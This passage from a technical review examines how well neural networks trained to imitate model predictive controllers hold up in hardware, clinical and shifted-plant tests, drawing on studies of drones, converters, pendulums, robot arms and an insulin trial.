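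Engineers can compensate for a delay they know about. For the cart-pole, Paluch and colleagues added a second copy of the training data in which the speeds were 20 milliseconds out of date. The race car takes about 80 milliseconds, or four control intervals, to respond to a measurement. The MPC controller therefore applies the action it planned for four steps ahead, and they found it essential to train the network on that later action too. This training fixes the car's 80-millisecond delay in the network's weights. If a new camera or a busier computer lengthened the delay, the network would still compensate for the old one.

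### The plant on the rig is still a model

The main limit of a HIL test is that a computer still calculates how the plant responds, so any wrong parameter or missing effect in the plant model is also present on the rig. If the model has the wrong growth factor for the one-state plant, as in the earlier example, the network will pass on the rig just as it did in the desktop simulation.

Lal, McKinnis and colleagues (2021), in *Formally Verified Switching Logic for Recoverability of Aircraft Controller*, ran into this limit with a fixed-wing test aircraft. A neural network flies the aircraft, with a classical linear controller as the fallback. At every step, the switching logic predicts where the network's action would take the aircraft. If the predicted state lies outside a permitted zone, the fallback acts instead. The safety argument treats the network as a black box, so it applies whether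 or not the network imitates a reference controller.

The researchers ran the controllers and the switching logic on the aircraft's own avionics. The on-board computer also calculated the simulated aircraft's motion, so the test did not include real sensor readings. The network was so stable that the switch would probably not have activated on an ordinary flight path, so the researchers had to design an oddly shaped course with several sharp turns to trigger it. They attribute the network's stability to its training on models similar to the one on the rig.

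On that course, the network was in control for 3,181 of 3,401 steps with the smallest permitted zone and for 3,345 with the largest. These figures show that the switching works on the simulated aircraft. The network's good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it would behave on a real aircraft, because training and testing used much of the same model.

The work on the avionics exposed timing problems. When data arrived late, the switch evaluated a state that the aircraft had already left, and could leave the network in control for too long. The team rewrote the Python program in C++ and ran parts of it in parallel to reduce the delay. Lal and colleagues also warn that low-cost sensors cannot directly measure the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) or the sideslip angle, so the computer has to estimate both. The estimates can be badly wrong when the aircraft is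 far from normal flight, which is when the switch depends on them most. Filtering out sensor noise adds further delay. The team planned real flight tests as the next step.

### Physical tests and unequal comparisons

A physical test uses the real plant instead of a model, but it often cannot compare the network with the reference on equal terms, because the reference may be too slow to run on the hardware.

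On the cart-pole, Paluch and colleagues ran the network on the chip 1,000 times a second. By the design software's estimate, the chip needs 3.64 microseconds to compute an action. They ran the MPC controller 50 times a second on a desktop computer. The network swung the pole up in about 2.5 seconds, reacted faster than the MPC controller when the target position changed, and kept the pole closer to upright. They attribute the improvement to the higher control rate. The network is therefore a useful replacement for the MPC controller, but the experiment cannot show how faithfully the network copies it, because the controller and the control rate changed together. Running both controllers 50 times a second would have separated the two effects.

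A direct comparison was harder still with the race car, because the MPC controller could not complete laps on the physical car. In simulation, the network took 17.51 seconds per lap and the MPC controller 15.82. For the physical tests, Paluch and colleagues compared the network with pure pursuit, a simpler method that steers towards a point further along the planned line. The network averaged 20.04 seconds per lap and pure pursuit 24.35. Under the network's control, the physical car was on average 0.326 metres from the planned line, compared with 0.086 metres in simulation, even though it ran at a lower speed setting. Some of this difference may come from errors in the estimated position, which the researchers suspect were larger at high speed. They also note that a mismatch between simulation and reality degrades the network's performance, as it does MPC's.

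Even when the reference controller cannot run on board, engineers can record the states the plant visits while the network controls it and compute the reference's actions for those states afterwards. They can then measure the network's approximation error at states from real operation, but not how the plant would have behaved under the reference.

Ducard and Carughi's drone had enough computing power to run its MPC controller 20 times a second. In two similar flights, the network's control loop ran 50 times a second and needed about a quarter of the MPC loop's computing time. In simulation, the network's average error in following the commanded velocity was 0.67 m/s, compared with 0.69 m/s for the MPC controller.

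This small advantage is not strong evidence that the network tracks as well as the reference, because Ducard and Carughi tried 16 combinations of networks on the same simulated manoeuvre and chose the best one. Excluding the single-layer designs, which did worst, errors ranged from 0.67 to 0.92 m/s. The network's controller also had a thrust correction that reduced the velocity error. The best combination did not include the network with the smallest error on held-out data, so closer agreement on single outputs did not lead to better flight.

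In real flight, the drone followed its commanded forward speed but drifted to the west. The training set contained about 8.5 million examples from 1,000 simulated flights, and every commanded path lay in a vertical plane that ran north. The researchers had left out eastward paths because the network learned them poorly. They think a sideways wind probably caused the drift. The real flight revealed a gap in the reference distribution that had not been obvious in simulated flights planned in the same vertical plane. For safety, the researchers limited the real flight to 10 m/s, while the simulated manoeuvre reached 15 m/s, so the physical evidence covers less of the drone's speed range.

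### Measuring the margin on a robot arm

Physical tests can also supply numbers for a proof. In *Safe and Fast Tracking on a Robot Manipulator*, Nubert, Köhler and colleagues (2020) designed a robust MPC controller for the KUKA LBR4+, an industrial-style arm, and needed a limit on their plant model's error. They moved the real arm, compared its state after each step with the model's prediction, and found a largest difference of 0.06. To be cautious, they designed the controller for 0.1. The differences grew when the arm accelerated harder, so the limit depends on how hard they accelerated it during the measurements.

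The MPC controller completed thousands of runs on the arm without coming close to an obstacle. It could compute a new plan only every 400 milliseconds, so the researchers trained a network to copy a version that plans every 40 milliseconds. To make the control law easier to learn, they had that version prevent the arm from hitting itself but ignore other obstacles. The MPC controller's runs are therefore not evidence that the network avoids obstacles.

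The network has 20 hidden layers and about five million weights, and the researchers trained it on about 50 million examples. It computes an action in about 1 millisecond, roughly 200 times faster than the MPC controller. The arm responds to a new target within 40 milliseconds, compared with 400 to 800 milliseconds under the MPC controller.

Nubert and colleagues divided the error margin between the model's error and the network's. They measured the network's error by its effect on the arm's next state, which wastes less of the margin than limiting every difference in the action equally. The network's error stayed within its share of the margin at about 90% of the sampled points. Since a run passes only if every point in it passes, the proportion of passing runs could be much lower. They acknowledge that the 90% rate is too low for a high-probability guarantee on whole runs, and they left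 such guarantees for the physical arm to future work.

The researchers saw no failures in the reported experiments with the network, but the commanded accelerations sometimes exceeded the permitted limit. The arm's control loop adds a strong feedback correction to the network's output, and the researchers attribute the excess mainly to this correction amplifying measurement noise. They suggest including the noise in the design or using weaker feedback. A back-to-back comparison of the network alone would not have found this problem, which arises from the combination of network, feedback and sensors.

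### A copied insulin algorithm tested in people

The University of Virginia's artificial-pancreas trial tested the network and its reference controller on the same people with type 1 diabetes. The trial protocol, *Adaptive Motif-Based Control (AMBC)* (2023), lists three earlier randomised trials of the reference, an MPC algorithm, and says the new trial aims to test whether a network version is safe and feasible.

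The fifteen participants used the two controllers in random order. This crossover design compares each person with themselves, so a participant whose blood sugar is hard to control affects both averages. According to the registry entry reproduced in Veeva's *Neural Net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)*, everyone knew which controller was in use. The entry lists a supervised hotel as the setting and 18 hours with each controller, slightly less than the 20 hours the university reported.

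The review *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* reports that participants spent 86.1% of the time in the target range with the network and 87.5% with the reference, a slightly larger gap than in the university's rounded figures. Their blood sugar was below 70 mg/dL for 1.9% of the time with the network and 1.8% with the reference. Over 20 hours, these differences amount to about 17 minutes and one minute.

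A trial like this can show that the network works with real sensors, real insulin and a real body, none of which a simulated patient fully reproduces. It would probably also have revealed any large, consistent difference from the reference. But fifteen sessions with the network are too few to show that dangerous events are rare. Even if none occurred, researchers could conclude with 99% confidence only that fewer than about 26% of similar sessions would include one. Similar averages also don't establish that the network is as good as the reference. To establish that, researchers would have to decide in advance how much worse the network may be and recruit enough people to rule out a larger difference.

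The setting also limits the evidence. In a supervised hotel, someone can step in before low blood sugar becomes dangerous, and a stay of less than a day is too short to cover most illnesses or gradual changes in insulin needs. The investigators could exclude people with adrenal disorders or uncontrolled thyroid disease if they thought the condition might interfere with the trial. Both conditions can change how the body responds to insulin, so the participants may have varied less than future users would.

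In the later trial of the miniature network, six participants spent a week at home with the network and a week with their usual commercial systems. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* reports that their average blood sugar was 161.3 mg/dL with the network and 168.0 mg/dL with usual care. The trial did not compare the network with the algorithm it copies, so this difference reflects the whole new system, including that algorithm, and does not measure how well the network copies it. The evidence on copying comes from the retrospective comparison of individual doses described earlier.

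The registry entry on Syfrah describes this trial as a small pilot without formal statistical power, meaning the researchers did not choose its size to detect a particular difference. TrialX's *AIDANET At Home Study*, a longer home trial of the same family of algorithms, has four-week phases, which leave more time for illness and changing routines. But it compares the system with commercial devices, so it too would not show whether a network and its reference still behave alike after weeks of ordinary use.

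## Why agreement can fail to carry over when conditions shift

A plant can change after testing. Springs soften, batteries run down, and a drone may have to carry an unplanned load. The network's weights stay the same, so it still computes the same output from the same input. But the effect of that output on the plant can change a great deal, as happens with the one-state plant when its growth factor is no longer 1.2.

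### Four failures in the one-state plant

Call the growth factor a. The outside disturbance w still lies between −0.4 and 0.4, and the network still outputs −0.7x + e, with an error e of at most 0.05 while x is between −1 and 1. The plant under the network then obeys

x′ = (a − 0.7)x + e + w

The loop factor, a − 0.7, determines everything else in the table. The last two columns give the largest deviation that a run starting on target can approach. The figures for the network assume that its error stays within 0.05 at every state, including those beyond 1, where nobody has tested it.

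| Growth factor a | Loop factor | Error margin for staying between −1 and 1 | Largest deviation, reference | Largest deviation, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 1.25 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 1.0 |
| 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.33 | 1.5 |
| 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1.75 | 1.05 | None | No limit | No limit |

The margin shrinks as a rises. At a = 1.6, the controller removes only a tenth of the deviation at each step, down from half at a = 1.2. The network is as accurate as before, but each error takes much longer to fade. An error of 0.05 in the same direction at every step can therefore move the state by 0.05 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.5 on its own, up from 0.1. The total disturbance the loop tolerates has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1, and the outside disturbance alone is four times this new limit.

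The plant can also leave the range in which engineers tested the network. The bound on the deviation, which includes the effect of the disturbance, rises from 0.9 to 4.5, but the test covered deviations only up to 1. If a run starts on target with a steady disturbance of 0.4 and a steady error of 0.05, the deviation is 0.45 after one step, 0.86 after two and 1.22 after three. From then on, the test results no longer bound the network's error, so the true deviation could go well beyond 4.5. A change in the surroundings can have the same effect even if the plant stays the same. If a stays at 1.2 but the disturbance reaches 0.6, the deviation can reach 1.3 even if the error stays within 0.05.

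A network can stop matching its reference when the reference adapts to a change. Suppose the engineers measure the new growth factor of 1.6 and retune the reference to u = −1.1x, so that the deviation halves at each step again. The reference again keeps the deviation within 0.8, but the network has no input for the growth factor and still outputs about −0.7x. At x = 1 the two differ by about 0.4, eight times the certified error. An MPC controller that estimates the plant's parameters while it runs would make this change by itself, so the network would become outdated even though nobody had modified either controller.

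If the reference stays fixed at u = −0.7x, both controllers fail at 1.75, even if the network copies the reference perfectly. The loop factor is then 1.75 − 0.7 = 1.05, so any deviation grows by 5% per step even without a disturbance. A deviation of 0.1 passes 1 after 48 steps.

Some shifts are harmless. If *a* fell to 1.0, the loop factor would be 0.3 and the network would keep the deviation within about 0.64.

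### What a comparison with the reference would show

Engineers who suspect a shift can compare the two controllers again in several ways, and each way reveals different failures.

| Failure | Outputs at the original test states | Outputs at states recorded in service | Paired simulations of the changed plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The margin shrinks | Still within 0.05 | Still within 0.05 while x is between −1 and 1 | The runs can differ by 0.5 instead of 0.1 |
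| The plant leaves the tested range | Still within 0.05 | Any larger error beyond x = 1 appears | Any larger error appears if the runs go there |
| The reference adapts | A difference of 0.4 at x = 1 | A similar difference wherever x is near 1 | The runs separate, since the loop factors are 0.5 and 0.9 |
| Both controllers fail | Still within 0.05 | No difference if the copy is exact | No difference if the copy is exact |

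Repeating the original test would therefore expose only the outdated copy, and only if the engineers use the retuned reference, because the network still passes against the old one. Paired simulations show more, but the engineers must first enter the new growth factor in the simulator. With the old value of 1.2, every pair of runs would look as good as before.

Comparing the network with the reference cannot reliably expose a failure that they share. A monitor could compute the reference's action at every step and raise an alarm when the network's action differs, but it would miss an overheating tank if both controllers chose the same action. Engineers need a check that does not depend on the reference, such as whether the plant stays within its limits.

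Comparing the network with the reference can also raise a false alarm. If a fell to 1.0 and the engineers retuned the reference to u = −0.5x to keep the loop factor at 0.5, the network would differ from the new reference by 0.2 at x = 1, which is four times the certified error, but it would hold the plant closer to its target than the new reference would.

### Power converters with changed components and loads

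Few experiments change a physical plant and then measure the network and its reference side by side. Izquierdo Gómez, López Gajardo and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Imitation Learning of Model Predictive Control through Importance Weighting*, did this with a dual active bridge, a converter that passes direct current between two voltages through an inductor and a transformer. Their MPC reference takes 7.2 microseconds per step, within the converter's limit of 20, so both controllers could run on the same board.

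The researchers trained two networks, each with ten hidden neurons, on a million random states. For the first, they weighted every state equally. For the second, they gave more weight to states similar to those in a recording of the reference controller running with a 30.6-ohm resistor as the load. The second network's error was about a third smaller than the first's on the recorded states, but about a tenth larger over the whole input region. Networks trained only on the recording could not keep the converter within its limits.

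They then lowered the inductance from 75.2 to 60.5 microhenries, about 20%, without changing the MPC controller's model or either network. The MPC controller and the weighted network still followed a step in the target voltage well, and responded faster than before. The equally weighted network overshot much more, oscillated, and kept the steady voltage error it had already shown before the change. Of the two networks, both trained to copy the same reference, the one that agreed with it more closely in normal operation also performed better with the changed inductor. This fits the idea that a smaller imitation error leaves more of the margin for other disturbances. However, the only evidence is plotted responses to a voltage step, which don't show how far the inductance could fall before the weighted network failed too.

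Part of this robustness probably comes from the reference's design. The MPC controller estimates the difference between the requested and delivered current, smooths it, and uses it to correct its predictions. Both networks receive this correction as one of their six inputs, and it provides some information about the changed inductor, whereas the network in the one-state example has no input that reflects a.

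The advantage reversed when the load changed. Izquierdo Gómez and colleagues started the converter with nothing connected to its output, then connected the resistor after 5 milliseconds. Before the connection, the weighted network had a relatively large voltage error because its training gave little weight to states without the resistor. After the connection, the network tracked the target accurately. The researchers conclude that engineers should test such networks both inside and outside the region that training emphasised.

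Sheng, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Neural Policy Distillation of Long-Horizon FCS-MPC*, show in simulation how a test at nominal conditions can miss a weakness. Their converter raises 120 volts to 180, and every 20 microseconds the controller picks one of four switching modes. They trained two networks to copy an MPC controller that looks five steps ahead, and improved both with DAgger. One network's initial data came partly from simulations that varied the input voltage, the load, and the values of the inductor and two capacitors, which ranged up to 30% above or below nominal. The other's came only from nominal conditions. The table gives each network's mean squared error in tracking its target current.

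| Test conditions | Trained on varied conditions | Trained on nominal conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Changed input voltage and load | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Changed input voltage, load and components | 0.29 | 23.0 |

The two networks look almost equally good in the first row, but their errors differ by a factor of nearly 80 in the last. Even in the last row, neither network exceeded the current limit, and the error in the output voltage only about doubled. A separate, slower controller regulates the voltage by setting the current target, which may have limited the damage.

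The experiment provides less evidence about agreement, because Sheng and colleagues give no figures for the reference MPC controller with changed components, and it might also have done badly. They compare it with the better-trained network only when the input voltage and load change. In that comparison, the network had smaller average errors in voltage and current than the reference, but its output voltage overshot by 25.5 volts, compared with 0.7 for the reference. The network chose the same switching mode as the reference 92% of the time on held-out data, but the overshoot can't be inferred from that figure.

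Other converter studies add feedback around the network or compare it with controllers it did not copy. *Deep Learning-Based Model Predictive Control for Resonant Power Converters* (2018) describes a network that copies MPC and can tolerate changed model parameters in simulation. Feedback adjusts the network's power target by 0.8 times the difference between the desired and measured power, so part of the robustness comes from this feedback. In *Neural Network Predictive Controller for Grid-Connected Virtual Synchronous Generator*, Saadatmand, Sanjarinia and colleagues (2019) changed the impedance of the electricity grid, which determines how the grid's voltage and current respond to an inverter feeding power into it. In their simulations, a neural predictive controller adapted to any impedance angle, while conventional controllers tracked their targets poorly on grids that were not mainly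 inductive. They did not compare the network with a reference it had copied, so the result concerns robustness and not agreement.

### Pendulums with the wrong parameters

The plant may differ from the model even before any wear. Hose, Gräfe and Trimpe (2024), in *Parameter-Adaptive Approximate MPC*, trained a network to copy an MPC controller for a cart-pole. They took the model's parameters from direct measurements and manufacturers' datasheets. When they later estimated the parameters of two real cart-poles from recorded motion, the estimates for both differed greatly from the model's values.

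| Quantity | Model | Commercial cart-pole | Self-made cart-pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart mass, including the motor's inertia (kg) | 0.506 | 0.866 | 1.006 |
| Motor force per volt (N) | 1.3 | 0.48 | 1.8 |
| Friction in the pole's hinge (N m s/rad) | 0.0002 | 0.0022 | 0.0102 |
| Mass added to the pole (kg) | 0.02 | 0 | 0.03 |

The network never swung the pole upright on either the commercial or the self-made machine, and the system settled into a repeating motion. A version that could correct its output for known parameters succeeded on both machines when it received the right values. When it ran on the self-made machine with the commercial machine's values, it made the pole spin indefinitely or drove the cart past its limits.

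The success with the correct values suggests that the original network imitated a controller with outdated parameters, and that an MPC controller with correct parameters would have worked. But Hose and colleagues do not report running the exact MPC controller with the old parameters on hardware. If it had also failed, the network would have been imitating a failing controller, and closer agreement would not have helped.

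They also changed the parameters one at a time in simulation, keeping the others at their nominal values. The uncorrected network could still balance the pole over some range of each parameter, and its range for the motor's force per volt was wider than the corrected network's. But the real machines differed from the model in several parameters at once, and tests that change one parameter at a time do not show that the controller can tolerate such a combination.

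Smaller mismatches may only degrade performance. In *Fine-Tuning of Neural Network Approximate MPC without Retraining via Bayesian Optimization* (2025), a network with roughly suitable parameters swung a real cart-pole upright, but the cart then oscillated around the centre of its rail until the researchers tuned the parameters further.

A network controlling a Furuta pendulum, whose pole hangs from a rotating arm, performed more consistently between simulation and hardware. *An Integrated Architecture for Data-Efficient Real-Time Neural Imitation* (2026) reports that the real swing-up closely followed the simulated one. Near the upright position the control signal oscillated rapidly, which the researchers attribute to sensor noise and remaining errors in the model, but the pendulum stayed stable. They suggest smoothing the network's output with a filter, though this would add some delay.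 The paper compares the real pendulum with a simulation of the network, so it does not show whether the MPC controller's signal would also have oscillated.

### Drones with added weight, wind and weaker rotors

Researchers at Delft University of Technology and the European Space Agency, including Dario Izzo, have flown drones with guidance and control networks. These networks copy optimal flight paths that a solver computes in advance on the ground, and they turn the drone's measured state directly into rotor speeds. The solver cannot run on board, so the researchers compare the network's flights with simulations or other controllers.

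Ferede, de Croon and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-end Neural Network Based Optimal Quadcopter Control*, trained a network to imitate optimal commands on 90,000 paths. On 10,000 held-out paths, its mean squared error was about 0.0003 on commands that range from 0 to 1, a typical error of about 1.7% of the range. In simulation, the drone flew between the corners of a 3-by-4-metre rectangle without overshooting. In real flight, it lost height on one side of the rectangle, sped up and overshot the corner. The researchers compared measured and modelled forces and found a pitching moment missing from their model, which may explain the loss of height. The network had copied the optimal commands well, but those commands were optimal for the modelled drone, which differed somewhat from the real one.

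The researchers trained a second network with three extra inputs for the difference between the measured and modelled moments. It overshot much less, though it still used more time and energy than in simulation. The training data included roll and pitch moments of up to 0.04 newton-metres. The researchers then fixed a weight to the drone's left side, which produced a roll moment of 0.06 newton-metres, 50% above the training maximum. The drone still completed its four laps, although more slowly than without the weight. A different type of controller, which follows a precomputed path, crashed with the weight at a speed setting it had handled without the weight. Because that controller is not the network's reference, the flights don't test agreement between the network and its reference. They do show that the network tolerated one change beyond its training range when it received measurements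 of that change.

In *Guidance & Control Networks for Time-Optimal Quadcopter Flight* (2023), Origer, De Wagter and colleagues studied the rotors' top speed, which falls as the battery drains. They observed a steady drop of about 1 revolution per minute (rpm) every second during a six-minute flight. For a controlled test, they capped the rotors at 11,000 rpm and gave the network either this limit or an incorrect one of 11,500 or 12,000 rpm. Since thrust rises roughly with the square of rotor speed, a limit of 12,000 rpm implies about 19% more thrust than the rotors could produce.

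The drone flew in all three cases, but the larger the false limit, the further it strayed from the optimal path, mostly during the first lap. In 10,000 simulated flights, the mean position error was about 4 centimetres with the correct limit and grew as the assumed limit rose above or fell below it. The researchers had expected a wrong limit to matter more, and concluded that it was not the main cause of the difference between simulation and reality. The network in the real flights balanced speed against energy use, which left some thrust in reserve.

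Plain behaviour cloning had a less favourable result in obstacle avoidance. *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection* (2025) reports that a cloned network avoided collisions in 41% of simulated runs and in 3 of 12 runs (25%) on a real quadcopter. This drop is weak evidence that moving to hardware did harm, because a network with a true success rate of 41% would succeed in three or fewer of 12 runs about one time in five. A second network, trained with disturbances that pushed the expert towards danger, succeeded in 9 of 12 real runs. If the two networks were equally safe, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 4% of the time.

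*RAPTOR* (2025) reports the widest range of changes that a copied controller withstood. The controller was a single network trained to imitate a set of teacher controllers. The researchers used it to fly a quadcopter in wind of about 7 metres per second, with gusts of 10. They loaded the quadcopter with up to 1.2 kilograms of water bottles, slightly more than its rated payload once they counted the battery. With half that load, it could still follow a planned path. The network also controlled a drone well when it was fitted with four different propellers, a combination that neither the network nor its teachers had been trained with.

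The network's hidden state carries information from one step to the next, so the network can adjust to the drone it is flying. No teacher had learned to fly a drone with mixed propellers, so agreement with the teachers could not have predicted this success. The flights are the only evidence for it, and demonstrations like these show what the network can do but don't provide a failure rate.

### How far feedback corrects a shift

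Many control engineers would object that feedback exists to deal with such changes. The converter with the smaller inductor, the drone with the uneven weight and the one-state plant all support this view. Without disturbances, the one-state plant's deviation dies away for any growth factor below 1.7, which is 42% above the original value.

A plant that settles can still exceed its limits. With the disturbance included, a tank that fails at a deviation of 1.5 is safe under the reference controller up to a growth factor of about 1.43. Under the network, it is safe up to 1.4, but only if the error limit of 0.05 also holds for deviations between 1 and 1.5, which nobody has tested.

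The existing proof ends much earlier, at a growth factor of 1.25, an increase of only 4%. The change in the plant uses the same margin as the network's error. A growth factor of 1.25 adds a push of 0.05x, at most 0.05 in the tested range, to the original plant. The disturbance and the network's error already use 0.45 of the original margin of 0.5, so this push can use up the rest. The feedback may well keep the tank safe between 1.25 and 1.4, but engineers need new evidence to show it.

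The guarantee that Alsmeier and colleagues prove for networks that imitate MPC has the same restriction, because it holds only if the reference controller can tolerate the network's error on the current plant. A reference that tolerates an error of 0.05 on the modelled plant may tolerate only 0.01 on the changed one, and measuring the network's accuracy again would not reveal the difference.

The task also affects how much feedback can correct errors. Origer and colleagues trained networks to fly a drone with goals ranging from least energy to shortest time. For least energy, the average control error was about 1.1% and the drone flew stably in simulation. Close to the shortest time, the error was about 3.4% and stable flight was already hard to maintain, even though the simulator used the same equations as the training data. The fastest paths run the rotors at their limits, which leaves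 little thrust for correcting mistakes.

Their example of the fastest possible landing from a height of 5 metres shows how a correction can come too late. The optimal plan is to descend quickly and then brake with all four rotors at full speed until touchdown. If the network assumes a top speed of 12,000 rpm when the rotors can reach only 10,000, it starts to brake 0.1 seconds too late. At 10 metres per second, the drone travels an extra metre in that time. The drone measures its rotor speeds, but it can detect the shortfall only after braking has begun, when no extra thrust is available. The researchers conclude that overestimating the top speed would always lead to a crash in such a landing.

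A successful test at one size of shift is also a poor guide to a larger one. In the one-state plant, raising the growth factor from 1.2 to 1.4 increases the largest deviation under the reference from 0.8 to 1.33. Raising it another 0.2, to 1.6, increases the deviation to 4.0, and at 1.75 the deviation has no limit. An engineer who tested only 1.4 would see the tank stay below 1.5 under the reference and would have little warning that it could fail within five steps at 1.6.

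## Extending the evidence to shifted conditions

Evidence gathered on one plant rarely holds for a changed one. Engineers can collect evidence over a range of plants before deployment, or they can monitor the plant during operation and switch to a simpler controller if it changes. Either way, they have to assume something about how far the plant can shift.

### Training and testing over a range of plants

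The most direct method is to randomize the plant's parameters in simulation. Sheng and colleagues did this for the power converter network that coped better with changed components.

Varying the plant's parameters at random also lets a test campaign cover a wider range of conditions. If 459 runs, each with a growth factor drawn uniformly between 1.2 and 1.6, produce no failures, engineers can claim with 99% confidence that fewer than 1% of such runs would fail. This claim is about the average over the range, so a network that failed on every plant above 1.599 would still pass the campaign about one time in three. It would then fail every time on a plant that had worn to 1.6.

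Training is more complicated because the reference may give different actions for different plants. Suppose the engineers retune the reference of the one-state plant to u = −(a − 0.5)x, so that the deviation halves at each step for any growth factor a. If the network's only input is x, the training data contain actions from −0.7x to −1.1x for the same state, and the squared error is smallest at their average, −0.9x. The table compares this network with three others, assuming a disturbance of up to 0.4 and a network error of up to 0.05 at every state.

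| Network | Output, apart from its error | Largest deviation at a = 1.2 | Largest deviation at a = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at 1.2 only | −0.7x | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Trained on the mixed actions | −0.9x | 0.64 | 1.5 |
| Trained on one cautious reference | −1.1x | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Trained with a as a second input | −(a − 0.5)x | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The averaged network lets the deviation reach 1.5 at a = 1.6, where the tank fails, although each reference it copied would have kept its own plant within 0.8. Copying a single reference that works across the range, such as u = −1.1x, avoids this, but that reference pushes harder than the original plant needs and tolerates delay less well. If measurements arrive one step late, the original plant still settles under −0.7x, but under −1.1x its oscillations grow by about 5% per step.

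Giving the network the parameter as an input avoids the compromise, but the engineers must then cover one more dimension with training points. They must also measure the growth factor to within 0.05 of its true value, because only 0.05 of the error margin is left.

Sensors can measure some parameters directly, such as battery voltage. Others, such as friction, must be inferred from how the plant moves, and a disturbance can produce the same motion. Suppose a steady disturbance of 0.4 holds the original plant at x = 0.8. The reference controller's action there is −0.56, so without it the plant would have moved to 1.36. A program that ignores the disturbance would divide 1.36 by 0.8 and estimate a growth factor of 1.7 instead of 1.2.

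### Correcting the output for a known change

Hose and colleagues avoid retraining altogether. Their cart-pole network learned from 368,000 solved MPC problems, which took more than 12,000 processor-core hours, so repeating the work for every new machine would be impractical. They train a second network to predict the sensitivity of the MPC controller's action, meaning how much the action would change per unit change in each parameter. Some optimisation software calculates these sensitivities along with the solution. The corrected action is

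u = κ_NN(x) + S_NN(x)(θ − θ₀)

where S_NN is the second network, θ₀ holds the parameters used in training, and θ holds the plant's actual parameters.

In the one-state plant, the sensitivity to the growth factor is −x. If the factor rises from 1.2 to 1.4, the correction is −0.2x and the total is −0.9x, which matches the retuned reference exactly. For most plants, the correction is only a straight-line approximation that gets worse as the parameters move away from θ₀.

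Hose and colleagues prove that the corrected loop is stable within a certain distance of θ₀. They assume that, for every parameter value considered, the MPC controller tolerates an error of up to η in its action. If the first network's error stays below η − ε, the remaining ε is available for the correction, and the loop is stable as long as

(E + L) ‖θ − θ₀‖ < ε

Here E is the largest error of the second network, and L bounds the error of the straight-line approximation. In the one-state plant, L is zero, and the disturbance leaves 0.1 of the margin for the network. The first network's error uses 0.05 of that. If the second network's error is at most 0.1, the growth factor can change by up to 0.5 before the correction's error uses the remaining 0.05. Without the correction, the proof covered changes only up to 0.05.

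The proof also assumes that the parameters are constant and known, and that the same constraints bind before and after the change. The last assumption fails easily. Suppose the actuator can push no harder than 0.5. At x = 0.8 the reference for the original plant is at that limit, so a small change in the growth factor doesn't change its action, and the sensitivity is zero. If the factor falls to 1.0, the retuned reference would push at only 0.4, but the corrected network still pushes at 0.5.

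In the simulations by Hose and colleagues, the correction widened the tolerated range of every parameter except the motor's force per volt. The successful runs on the two real cart-poles used the same pair of networks, running on a microcontroller that costs a few dollars. Together, the networks took less than 2 milliseconds to compute each action, out of the 50 milliseconds available. Tuning took minutes instead of weeks.

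The carts still drifted slowly back and forth along their rails. The researchers attribute this to the pole's bearing sticking at low speed. Their model leaves out this effect and no value of θ can describe it, so the method cannot correct for it. The paper also gives no values of η or L for the cart-pole, so the hardware results cannot be checked against the theorem. The researchers note that ignoring changes in the binding constraints can work well in practice if the parameters change little.

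### Keeping two closed loops close together

Other proofs cover a whole set of plants. *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Using the Keep-Close Approach* (Zenati and Aouf, 2026) compares two closed loops that start from the same state. The reference controller runs a linear model of the plant in one loop, and the network runs the real, uncertain plant in the other. The aim is to limit how far apart the two outputs can drift.

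Because the reference runs on the original plant, a failure that the two controllers share can show up in this comparison as a growing distance between the loops.

The one-state plant shows how the calculation works. Let x̂ be the deviation under the reference on the original plant, and x the deviation under the network on a plant with growth factor a. Both face the same disturbance, so it cancels when one equation is subtracted from the other. The distance d = x − x̂ then obeys

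d′ = (a − 0.7)d + (a − 1.2)x̂ + e

The first term carries forward the existing distance, the second comes from the change in the plant, and the third is the network's error. If a is at most 1.4 and x̂ stays within 0.8, then d never exceeds (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.05) / 0.3 = 0.7. The network therefore keeps the plant within 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5, provided its error also stays within 0.05 beyond the tested range. If a is 1.7 or above, there is no limit on d.

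Zenati and Aouf extend this reasoning to nonlinear plants with several states. They describe the uncertain part of the plant by integral quadratic constraints, which are inequalities that limit its output relative to its input over time. They account for the network through its slope and its copying error. They then use an optimisation program to search for an energy-like function of the state that proves a bound for every plant satisfying the inequalities. One bound, γ, limits the deviation accumulated over the run as a fraction of the accumulated size of the reference loop's signals. Another, σ, limits the deviation at any moment.

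Their first example is a robot arm with one joint. Gravity's pull depends on the sine of the joint's angle, while the linear reference model uses the angle itself. The difference between the two is the uncertain part, and it is at most 0.364 times the angle for angles up to 90 degrees. The calculated γ is 0.040.

The second example is a capsule landing on Mars with a network trained to follow Apollo's landing guidance. The guidance is nonlinear, so the researchers fitted a linear reference loop to it. γ is between 0.10 and 0.20 for the three position coordinates and between 0.012 and 0.024 for the velocities. In 100 simulated landings, the capsule started more than 8 kilometres from the target along one axis and about 4 kilometres along the other. It touched down within 170 metres of the target along the first axis and within 460 metres along the second.

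These results are less conclusive than the theorems behind them. The researchers use γ to draw a band around the reference's path and treat the band as a limit at every moment, but γ limits only the accumulated deviation. An error of 1 radian that lasts a hundredth of a second has an accumulated size of 0.1. The band should use σ, but they give no values for it in either example. They also label one of the two landings they plot in detail as failed, although they state that the output stayed inside the expected region. A capsule can stay fairly close to its reference over a long descent and still miss the landing site.

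The figures for the arm also need checking. The published slopes imply that, near rest, the network adds 11.2 units of torque per radian in the direction of the displacement, while gravity pulls back with 10. If these figures are correct, the arm is unstable at rest and no finite γ can exist.

Neither example tests a large change in the plant. The arm's mass stays fixed, and air resistance on the capsule is less than 2% of the engine's maximum thrust. Zenati and Aouf acknowledge that their analysis treats time as continuous, so it leaves out computing delays, sampling and rounding. It also requires a smooth network, which excludes the ReLU networks that most of the other methods use.

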